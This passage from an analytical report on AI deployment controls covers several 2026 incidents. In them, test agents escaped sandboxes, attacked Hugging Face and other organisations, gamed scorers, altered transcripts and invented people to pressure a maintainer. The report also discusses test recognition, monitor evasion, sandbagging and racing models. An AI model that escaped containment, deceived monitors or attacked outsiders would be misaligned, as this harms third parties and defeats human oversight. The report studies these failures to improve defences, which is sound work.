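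| 90% | almost 100% | 34.9% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 90.4% |

This assumes the attempts are independent and that failed ones don't expose the attacker. Greater reliability is very valuable to the business but barely helps the attacker, who was already nearly certain to succeed.

It doesn't make the attacker any less successful either. India's chief economic adviser makes this objection in a Mint article discussing the Financial Times column. He expects commercial incentives to make AI reliable, but thinks that making dangerous uses fail is a separate choice that markets don't reward. He is right about misuse, since a bank that buys a coding agent gains nothing directly when the same model refuses to help someone else make a weapon. But his distinction works less well for accidents, because an agent that deletes a customer's records is both unreliable and dangerous, and the customer will pay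 to avoid that.

There is little independent evidence on what buyers did. In response to Fable's suspension, the law firm Steptoe told other law firms not to let critical work depend on a single model. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), by the technology advisory firm Forrester, treats the two-part release as a matter of data retention and vendor risk. Both sources offer opinions about risk rather than sales data, but they suggest that buyers care whether a model will remain available and who keeps their data.

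Safety controls can make both of these worse. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to look for misuse, which is a problem for companies that don't allow suppliers to keep any data. It is now preparing a version of the monitoring that runs on data stored in the customer's own systems. Buyers put pressure on the company to redesign this control, but not to strengthen it.

Organisations clearly wanted the restricted model. Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, and an engineer at Mozilla said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results in searches for flaws in the Firefox browser. These organisations wanted the dangerous capability itself, for defence. The restrictions made Anthropic willing to sell it to them but did not create their demand for it.

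### Would competition have brought the releases anyway?

There is good reason to think the controls made Fable 5's release possible. Anthropic announced in April that wider access would depend on safeguards, before it knew whether it could build them. It then gave up two months of public sales of its best model. It still gives only vetted organisations direct access to Mythos, although other customers would presumably buy it. Help Net Security reports that unvetted enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a service that scans code for flaws. If Anthropic had used safeguards only as an excuse, it would have had little reason to keep direct access restricted for months after the public launch.

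OpenAI's case depends more on trusting the company, which wrote the framework, rated the model and judged its own safeguards good enough. Still, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra at some commercial cost, which makes it easier to believe that the company would have held back the first Astra too.

Other developers have released models with much weaker controls. Google and xAI, for example, released the models that were easy to jailbreak in FAR.AI's comparison. Those models were probably less dangerous than Mythos, so the cases aren't exactly comparable, but they do show that strong controls are a condition of release only when the developer or a government insists on them.

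Competition would also have weakened Anthropic's resolve, because it is much harder to withhold a model when customers can buy a similar one elsewhere. Ball thought Mythos was about as capable as one would expect from its size and computing power. If so, rivals were bound to catch up. By November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was ahead of Fable 5.2 on one test of business tasks, 53.9% to 51.4%, according to Anthropic's own figures.

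If Anthropic would have kept Fable 5 restricted without safeguards until a rival released something comparable, the controls gave the public this level of capability about three months early. OpenAI began releasing Astra 86 days after Fable 5 went on sale. If OpenAI would also have withheld Astra without controls, the wait would have been longer, but probably not indefinite, because Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that open-weight models are only a few months behind the leading ones.

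## Do deployment controls hold as models grow stronger?

Controls that are good enough for one model may be too weak for the next. In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each discovered or disclosed that agents under test had attacked people or companies outside the test. The testers had switched off some of the controls that customers' agents run under. The incidents were therefore not failures of a finished product, but they provide unusually detailed evidence of what capable agents do when the remaining controls have a gap.

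### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. Each agent ran in its own sandbox with no direct connection to the internet. Agents had to fetch software packages from an internal store, and separate network controls blocked other routes out. OpenAI also meant to keep the agents from contacting one another.

OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests so that it could measure the models' full ability. The agents also ran without the product's standing instructions to stay within bounds and without the second model that reviews risky actions. The incident involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, did most of the damage.

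The trouble began during training in May. OpenAI had accidentally given some agents tasks that required files they had no permitted way to get. One agent tried to reach the internet through the package store and failed. Another left a note in the store asking whether any other had the file it needed. More agents found the note and added their own, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in the store to get onto the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity at the time.

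On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. A week later, the agents' traffic crashed the store. Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it, so they rebuilt it and blocked the routes they knew about. The incident response leaders still didn't realise how important the agents' messages were. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found a different, previously unknown flaw and were back on the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warnings.

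In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two from METR and one from Redwood Research, reconstructed the following days from about 1,300 transcripts and a record of the agents' messages. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents exploited flaws in the company's systems and used login details that people had left exposed online. According to OpenAI, they ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to administering several groups of servers.

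The agents were trying to get a passing score. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, but they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI describes the attack as a search for solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer didn't read transcripts, so the agents could have got full marks without attacking anyone.

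OpenAI's controls did little to end the attack. Most of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, probably because an outside process killed them, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until 20 July, after a separate alert about its own systems.

Besides pausing some of its training, OpenAI has since removed the package store from these environments. It now runs high-risk work in stronger sandboxes behind two separate layers of network control. It has also extended monitoring of the agents' written reasoning to training and testing. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that such an alert is false.

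### The incidents at Anthropic and AISI

Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations during its own cyber tests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) attributes this to a configuration mistake that left another company's testing environment connected to the open internet.

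AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker could, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to put pressure on its maintainer, who refused the code.

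AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and no agent escaped its sandbox or attacked AISI's other systems. The first alert came on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour.

### Bad configuration or stronger models

All three incidents can be seen as ordinary failures of configuration and security practice, which engineers can correct. OpenAI set impossible tasks and let a test continue after an alarm, and someone left Anthropic's test environment connected to the internet. AISI's instructions listed the networks that agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but according to OpenAI, they didn't cover how agents were allowed to use the open internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed.

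OpenAI's later experiments support this view. When OpenAI ran the same kind of test with its product's harness and instructions, the tendency to attack surrounding systems fell more than 100-fold. The model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI checked. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But the harness and review experiments were preliminary, OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like, and the outside investigation didn't cover safeguards.

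A 100-fold reduction may also be too little when a company runs many agents. Suppose it launches 20,000 agents and, without the usual controls, one in 100 would attack its surroundings. The reduction would lower the average number of attacks from 200 to two, but there would still be an 86% chance of at least one. At OpenAI, a note from a single agent was enough to start the message board that hundreds of others joined.

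Others would point out that similar mistakes did much less harm when models were weaker. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. OpenAI's repairs to the package store lasted less than two days because the agents found a flaw that OpenAI's engineers didn't know about. If a stronger model will always find a flaw that the engineers missed, safety depends more on whether the model looks for one.

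Let w be the chance that an agent tries to exceed its limits on a given task, and b the chance that it gets past the controls if it tries. The rate of breaches is then

$$h = w \times b$$

Suppose an agent tries to breach its controls on 5% of its tasks. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, it causes an average of one breach every 2,000 tasks. A stronger model that tries just as often but succeeds half the time causes one every 40 tasks. Halving the rate of attempts would prevent one breach per 4,000 tasks with the weaker model and one per 80 with the stronger. The same improvement in the model's disposition therefore prevents fifty times as many breaches with the stronger model.

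In AISI's tests, the rate at which models tried to cheat did not clearly rise as models improved. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 tried to get round the rules in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Two Anthropic models did so in 9.1% and 7.8% of runs. These figures include shortcuts as well as forbidden actions, so we can't tell from them whether models have become more willing to do something serious.

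The July runs suggest that models differ in disposition. Under much the same conditions, nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included an unsanctioned action, compared with one of Sol's 35 and none of the other five models' 44. The runs weren't independent, because agents left accounts and messages that later agents used, so the true difference may be smaller. AISI found that some agents took unsanctioned actions even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly, so impossible tasks can't fully explain the behavior.

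A bad configuration can also make the model itself more inclined to misbehave. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for breaking out of their limits. One agent got full credit for copying a hidden program that it was supposed to recreate. Agents probed their limits in this way more often as training went on. The research model had also trained while the first message board was available, so the mistakes in May probably contributed to the agents' behaviour in July. Fixing a training environment can therefore improve the model as well as the controls that contain it.

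### Testing the two explanations on Astra

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested it in a simulation where it could repeat the kind of attack seen in July without affecting any real system. AISI again switched off the cyber classifiers. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims by corrupting software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. If Astra and Sol had the same number of runs, these percentages imply at least 48 each, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. Even with that few runs, chance would rarely produce so large a gap.

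The rate of completed attacks rose with each stronger model, which is consistent with capability being the problem, but this rate combines w and b. If Sol and Astra had both tried in 32% of runs, with Sol succeeding in 20% of its attempts and Astra in 90%, they would have completed attacks in 6.4% and 28.8% of runs, so skill alone could explain the entire gap. But AISI also found that Astra took various unsanctioned actions more often, including posting comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, so skill probably isn't the only difference.

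Changing the instructions also made a large difference. After AISI rewrote them to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra completed such attacks only occasionally. MindStudio, a software vendor, reports that Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs (12%) before a change of this kind and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) after it. The 12% can't be the same count as the 29.2%, and the vendor's account is second-hand, but it agrees with AISI's description. Clear instructions removed most of the problem, but only the model's disposition or another control could deal with the small remainder.

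Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. This improvement didn't help because nobody was there to answer. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

OpenAI's tests ranked the two models the other way round. Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to company figures quoted in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

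| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI simulation: completed a supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| AISI's hardened network: completed runs that broke in | none | 11 of 11 |

Both sets of results could be right, because a model can behave well in situations that resemble its training and badly in others. On 9 September, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain how the tests relate to Astra's training and to the Hugging Face incident. It added that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that Astra is reliable in every setting.

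The last row of the table measures only skill, because the models were assigned to break in. AISI spent five months building this network, called Zero Energy, with strong defences and no deliberate way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected it to withstand every model released in 2026. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its attempts. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median cost of a successful run fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

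Real networks may be harder to attack in some ways than Zero Energy, which nobody was watching for intruders and which had one of Windows' main protections turned off. A mistake in the network's settings also let the models start further inside than AISI had intended. Yet AISI had help from a security company and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, and still made a mistake that the models exploited. Good engineering reduces the number of such mistakes but is unlikely to eliminate them. However, when Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested Astra and Sol against current commercial products, neither model solved any of the hardest challenges.

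### When a model recognises a test

Developers decide which controls a model needs partly by testing how it behaves without them. This works only if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. AISI's main reservation about its simulated comparison is that Astra may have noticed the environment was artificial and acted differently.

Suppose a model goes out of bounds on a fraction r of real tasks but always behaves well when it recognises a test, and that it recognises a fraction t of tests. The tester will measure

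$$m = (1 - t)\,r$$

If r is 10% and t is 80%, the measured rate is 2%. A company that relied on this figure would expect 200 violations in 10,000 tasks and get 1,000. If the next model recognised 95% of tests, the measured rate would fall to 0.5% without any improvement in behaviour. Testers could correct for this if they knew t, but a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

The error can also go in the opposite direction. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may attack more freely because it believes no real person would suffer. AISI couldn't establish when its agents in July understood that they were acting in the real world, or to what extent they thought the scenario was fictional. So the 29.2% could be too high or too low as an estimate of what Astra would do elsewhere.

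OpenAI's system card measures a related problem it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it instead of only doing the task. OpenAI uses the term oversight gaming when the model acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines the test's result. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did this on a large scale, although the scorer they planned around didn't exist.

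Wijk and colleagues also found that at least 20% of the agents in their data showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and that about 7% had altered some entries. The alterations they found were small experiments, but better forgeries would have been harder to notice. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. But outside investigators had received transcripts with false entries, so a company needs a record that agents can't alter.

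### When a model's reasoning reveals less

A reasoning model's written working, or chain of thought, is one of the most useful things a monitor can read. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents wrote openly about cheating and deceiving the scorer, and some noted that the attack was out of scope and unethical before they joined it. A monitor would have found this misconduct much easier to detect from the reasoning than from the commands alone.

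Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. OpenAI reports that Astra, the newer model, has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When told to hide its ability in tests, Astra could deliberately do badly without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI found no sign that Astra concealed messages in ordinary text, and infers that evasion is probably mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Presumably a model can leave out the steps of an easy task more safely than those of a hard one.

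This also makes apparent progress on alignment harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 cases. Forty flags for Astra could mean that it misbehaved 50 times and the monitor caught the same share, or that it misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught only 40. Astra also did better on OpenAI's other tests, which makes the first explanation more likely. But those tests are less reliable if the model recognises them, which would make it harder to tell whether the monitor is missing more cases.

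Training could weaken monitoring further. A company that punished incriminating reasoning might mostly teach the model to hide it, as happened with FAR.AI's probes. Researchers in AI control therefore design safeguards that assume the model is trying to subvert them.

OpenAI points out that its evidence of evasion comes mainly from tests that instructed Astra to evade the monitors, and that overall Astra broke safety and security limits less often than Sol. The newer model may well be both better behaved and harder to check, but a developer has less reason to trust that good behaviour when monitoring, one of the main ways to confirm it, is becoming less reliable.

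### Open-weight models

The controls described so far rely on the developer, or someone the developer trusts, running the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own computers without the classifiers, monitoring or account reviews. They can also train it further, which can undo its learned refusals. Open-weight models therefore normally run without classifiers or product safeguards, the same conditions that made this year's tests unusual.

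Researchers can measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by counting the months between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open one matching it. Narayanan and Kapoor put the lag at a few months, which limits how long a developer's controls can protect the public from a particular ability. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the lag for hacking were three to nine months, an open-weight model with similar skills would appear between December 2026 and June 2027.

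That range is only an illustration, because the lag in general ability may not match the lag in one dangerous skill. An open model could catch up on mathematics or ordinary programming and still be much worse at a 15-hour attack on a hardened network. It could also catch up on attacks sooner. General test scores don't show which is more likely, so AISI would need to run open models on networks such as Zero Energy to find out.

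A delay of a few months may still be valuable, because defenders can use the restricted model, as in Project Glasswing, before attackers have anything similar. The delay becomes much less useful if organisations take longer than that to repair the flaws they find.

Theft could end the delay much sooner, because a thief with a closed model's weights could run it as freely as an open one. This is one reason to encrypt the weights, as OpenAI does with Astra's. Developers of open models have to build protection into the weights before release. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo than training the model to refuse. But it would be a poor way to prevent hacking, because attacking software takes much of the same knowledge as writing and repairing it.

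### Controls that don't depend on the developer

The companies that host models and other online services can still apply some controls. Many people rent the expensive hardware needed to run a large model, and its owner can check who they are and watch for signs of an attack. After AISI's incident, the code-hosting service GitHub helped remove what the agents had left behind. Hosts can do little about a government or criminal group that can run the model on its own computers.

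People who use open models honestly can still put them in a sandbox, restrict their permissions and keep backups out of their reach. These controls protect against an agent's mistakes for the same reasons they do with a closed model. They don't protect outsiders from a malicious user, who would not set them up.

Likely targets are in a better position because their defences work whether the attacker uses an open model, a stolen model or no model. In AISI's incident, the people the agents targeted prevented the worst outcomes. The maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of a file opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI thought that several cases came close to causing worse harm, because human vigilance prevented it rather than a technical barrier.

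Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that, after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations to disconnect systems that don't need the internet, take old systems offline if they can't be patched, and deal with flaws within hours instead of days. It also said they should be able to isolate a compromised system and restore it from tested backups. Peter Haigh, the agency's deputy chief technology officer, acknowledged that none of this advice is new.

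Organisations that have ignored the same advice for years may not all follow it now. Haigh noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many networks in use. A bank can afford people who repair flaws within hours, but a small charity probably can't. A hospital can't easily switch off an old system that its scanners depend on. Relying on targets to defend themselves therefore moves much of the work from a few AI companies to organisations with far less money and expertise.

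### Stronger models on the defending side

A more capable model can also be a better safeguard. In December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, stated that the time testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. AISI could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested.

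Astra also resists prompt injection better than Sol. In OpenAI's automated tests, which hid instructions in outside material, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI achieved this by training Astra against an AI attacker, so AI capability contributed directly to defence. However, the result comes from OpenAI's own tests, and attacks unlike those used in training may succeed more often.

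Defenders can also use strong models to look for flaws in their own systems, as OpenAI did when it had agents try to break out of its rebuilt training environment. Defenders have an advantage because they can see the source code and repair the flaws they find. But they need to find every serious flaw before an attacker finds one, and a repair protects only those who install it.

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident is one of the few public examples of using AI to examine other AI on a large scale. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site to study transcripts that were often millions of tokens long. They used about $400,000 worth of GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis. They believe a similar investigation would have been infeasible in that time without AI. However, the agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the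 point of view of the agent they were examining.

Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. They worried that reading so many messages between cooperating agents might encourage it to collude. A different model would be less likely to share the suspect's weaknesses, although any model strong enough for the work may have its own problems.

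Better monitors also help only if somebody acts on their alerts. OpenAI's existing tools raised two alerts before the attack on Hugging Face began, and neither stopped the testing for more than a few days. OpenAI is working on software that would stop a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

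## If controls let more capability be used, does total risk fall?

A control can work as designed and still increase total harm, because people may respond to it by using AI more. The invented firm gives its agent 20 tasks without controls and 60 with them. If the controls halve the expected harm per task, total expected harm still rises by half because there are three times as many tasks. The total would fall only if the controls cut harm per task by more than two thirds. Even that might not be enough, because mistakes do more damage in the 40 extra tasks.

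People who get better protection take more risk, which cancels some of the added safety. Economists call this offsetting behaviour, or risk compensation. Most of the evidence is about cars.

### What drivers did with safer cars

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required new cars to have several safety features, including seat belts for every occupant, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, tried to measure how many lives the rules had saved. He told Chicago Booth Review (2016) that his research assistant estimated what the death rate would have been without them and "couldn't find any benefit". Peltzman concluded that drivers who were less likely to be hurt in a crash drove more recklessly and had more accidents.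 He was more cautious in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975), where he called the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

Other researchers disputed the size of the effect. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed to studies in which belts and safety standards had substantially reduced deaths inside cars. Peltzman had claimed that extra deaths outside the cars cancelled this gain. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting but wrote that the engineering benefits "appear to swamp" it. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) noted that most tests had found some offsetting but relied on aggregate data, such as national totals. Totals can't show whether the people who drove worse were the ones with safer cars.

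Offsetting seems to be stronger among people who compete. According to *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and the safety changes made between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Racing drivers gain much more from driving faster in safer cars than commuters, who save only a few minutes. AI companies are probably more like racing drivers.

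### A developer that chooses how widely to deploy

A small model shows when offsetting matters. Suppose a developer chooses x, the amount of use it allows. Each unit of use brings a benefit b. The total harm is hx²/(2k), where h is the danger of the technology and k is the quality of the controls. Harm grows faster than use because the developer starts with the safest jobs and moves on to riskier ones. The developer bears a share s of the harm, through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its own systems, and other people bear the rest. It therefore maximises

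$$bx - s\,\frac{hx^2}{2k}$$

One more unit of use earns the developer b and costs it shx/k. It expands until the two are equal, which gives

$$x = \frac{bk}{sh}$$

The table shows what happens when b is 10, h is 1 and the quality of the controls doubles.

| Share of harm the developer bears | Quality of controls | Use | Benefit | Harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 10 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
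| 100% | 2 | 20 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 40% | 1 | 25 | 250 | 312.5 | −62.5 |
| 40% | 2 | 50 | 500 | 625 | −125 |

When the quality of the controls doubles, the fully responsible developer doubles its use from 10 to 20, and the harm doubles from 50 to 100. The harm would have fallen to 25 if use had stayed at 10, but society is still better off because the benefit grows by more than the harm. A developer that bears only 40% of the harm already deploys far too much, and better controls lead it to deploy even more.

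Putting the developer's choice of x back into the benefit and the harm gives

$$\text{net value} = \frac{b^2k}{sh}\left(1 - \frac{1}{2s}\right)$$

The part in brackets is positive only if s is more than one half. Better controls therefore multiply the existing net value, whether it is a gain or a loss.

People may disagree about deployment controls because they are looking at different columns of this table. Those who weigh benefits against harms should welcome better controls whenever developers bear more than half the harm, but anyone who thinks no benefit could make up for a catastrophe will look only at the harm, which rises in both cases.

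Responsibility and controls are also complements here, meaning that each adds more value when the other is stronger. Raising the share of the harm that the developer bears from 40% to 100% adds 112.5 to net value when the controls have quality 1, and 225 when they have quality 2.

### What the result depends on

This result depends mostly on the assumption that each unit of use is as valuable as the last, so the developer's incentive to expand never weakens. In practice, customers have a limited amount of work worth handing over. Suppose that extra use becomes less valuable, so the total benefit is 10x − x²/2. Doubling the quality of the controls from 1 to 2 then lowers the harm from 12.5 to 11.1 if the developer bears all of it, and from 25.5 to 17.4 if the developer bears 40%.

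So better controls now reduce harm, especially with the less responsible developer, which was already using the model for nearly everything worth doing and had little room to expand its use. But while controls are poor, improving them still increases harm. For the fully responsible developer, raising control quality from 0.25 to 0.5 increases use enough to raise harm from 8 to 11.1.

The one-half threshold also depends on other assumptions. If harm grows with the cube of use, the threshold falls to one third. If users gain as much from the product as the developer does, total benefits double and the threshold in the original model falls to one quarter.

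Another assumption in the model is that controls protect everyone equally, but a seat belt protects its wearer and not pedestrians. Suppose a control protects only the customer, and harm to outsiders grows with the square of use regardless of the control's quality. If the customer chooses how much to use the system based only on harm to itself, doubling the control's quality doubles use and quadruples the harm to outsiders. A sandbox that keeps an agent away from its owner's files but lets it contact any server could have this effect.

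Finally, the developer in the model knows how good its controls are. If it overestimated them, the result could be worse than if it knew they were weak. For example, a developer that bears all the harm and thinks the quality is 2 when it is really 1 chooses a use of 20. The benefit and the harm are then both 200, so the net value is zero, compared with 50 if it had known the true quality.

### When developers race

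Developers in a race have another reason to take risks, because caution may let a rival win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives an early model of this, in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level q from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (no risk). A team's score is its capability minus q, so caution slows it down. The highest-scoring team wins, and its AI works with probability q and otherwise causes a disaster.

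A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is the team's enmity, which is 1 if the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and nobody knows how capable anyone is. The teams settle on a safety level as follows:

1. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ.
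2. Winning is worth qe more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εqe/μ.
3. It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster, which costs it ε/n.
4. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

$$q = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 50% and five teams choose 20%, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Halving the enmity removes the risk entirely with two teams and lowers it to 60% with five.

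Knowing more about the teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, full enmity and μ at 2, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows anyone's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own and 42% if everyone knows everyone's. A team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners on safety.

In this model, risk falls when safety reduces capability less. Halving the capability lost per unit of safety would have the same effect as doubling μ, and would lower the chance of disaster with five teams from 80% to 60%. But the teams choose only how carefully to build the AI, so they can't respond to a safety breakthrough by building a more powerful AI.

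Robert Trager and four co-authors added that choice in a 2022 working paper on what they call the safety-performance tradeoff. According to Modeling Cooperation, which built an interactive version of their model, each level of performance has a highest level of safety that a company can reach, and a breakthrough raises it. The company can keep its performance the same and become safer, or it can use some of the improvement to build a more capable and riskier system to beat its rivals. In some cases competition uses up the whole improvement.

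Cheaper safety is least likely to reduce risk when the improvement is small and companies still have room to raise performance. It always reduces risk when companies have already reached the point where raising performance further is prohibitively expensive. Companies that care little about safety are the most likely to have reached that point, so their risk may fall the most. The same pattern appears in the version of the deployment model where extra use becomes less valuable.

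In the safety-performance model, a breakthrough can also raise total risk. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice, because it requires a breakthrough that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for deciding who wins. However, the model leaves out safety research that raises the performance boundary, as reinforcement learning from human feedback arguably did. If research does this, some of the safety gain is again offset, even for companies at the boundary.

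Cheaper computing power can have a similar effect. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers divide their computing power between performance and safety. If a developer doubles both, the odds that it avoids a disaster change by a factor of

$$2^{\alpha - \theta\beta}$$

where α and β measure how well computing power produces safety and performance, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. With α and β at 0.5, the odds fall by 16% if θ is 1.5 and rise by 19% if θ is 0.5. The model therefore gives a condition for growth to make AI more dangerous, namely that θ is greater than α/β. θ could even be negative in a market where only safe products perform well, and Jensen and colleagues give self-driving cars as an example.

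They also found that a very large subsidy to a careful developer improves safety, because the developer can win easily and has plenty left to spend on safety. But a subsidy to a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rivals often lowers safety.

### How much of the gain a race might use up

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies racing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint profits, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6%.

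The companies race because each counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, and because finishing sooner improves its chance of winning the commercial prize. A racing company will delay another month only if that lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, while under the common rule a reduction of 0.0025 is enough.

If safety research became 25% more productive and companies kept to the old pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the companies would respond by raising the share of computing power they put into capability research from 50% to 61%, and the chance would fall only to 66%. Across the improvements that Gan tried, racing offset between 26% and 34% of the gain, which is enough to matter but not enough to make safety research pointless.

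These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of commercial competition so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%. If that chance is below about 12%, the model can't reproduce a race this fast, and surveys of AI researchers cited in the paper give medians of 5–10%. The model also leaves out income from customers, so it describes how fast companies develop AI but not how widely they deploy what they have.

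### Pacing development or only release

Dario Amodei's call in September to pace the frontier was about development. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) summarises his second essay, of 30 November, in which he announced Anthropic's training delay and asked for federal law built on five principles:

- Companies would assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally, as well as before release.
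- Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models, and a regulator could ban a release.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with the access of an employee.
- The law would limit how fast AI can improve itself without human involvement.
- It would also limit the pace of the most capable models, preferably by barring companies from training or deploying models above set levels of capability without matching safeguards.

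A company would at first have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. It could not use a newly trained model for any capability research in the first 14 days, though safety work could go on.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman replied within hours by proposing a ceiling on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. According to UA.News, a company would have to prove that its safeguards work at one level before moving to the next, and the ceiling would rise as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman did not say what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI proposes to measure progress by how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that companies calculate this differently, which makes their results hard to compare.

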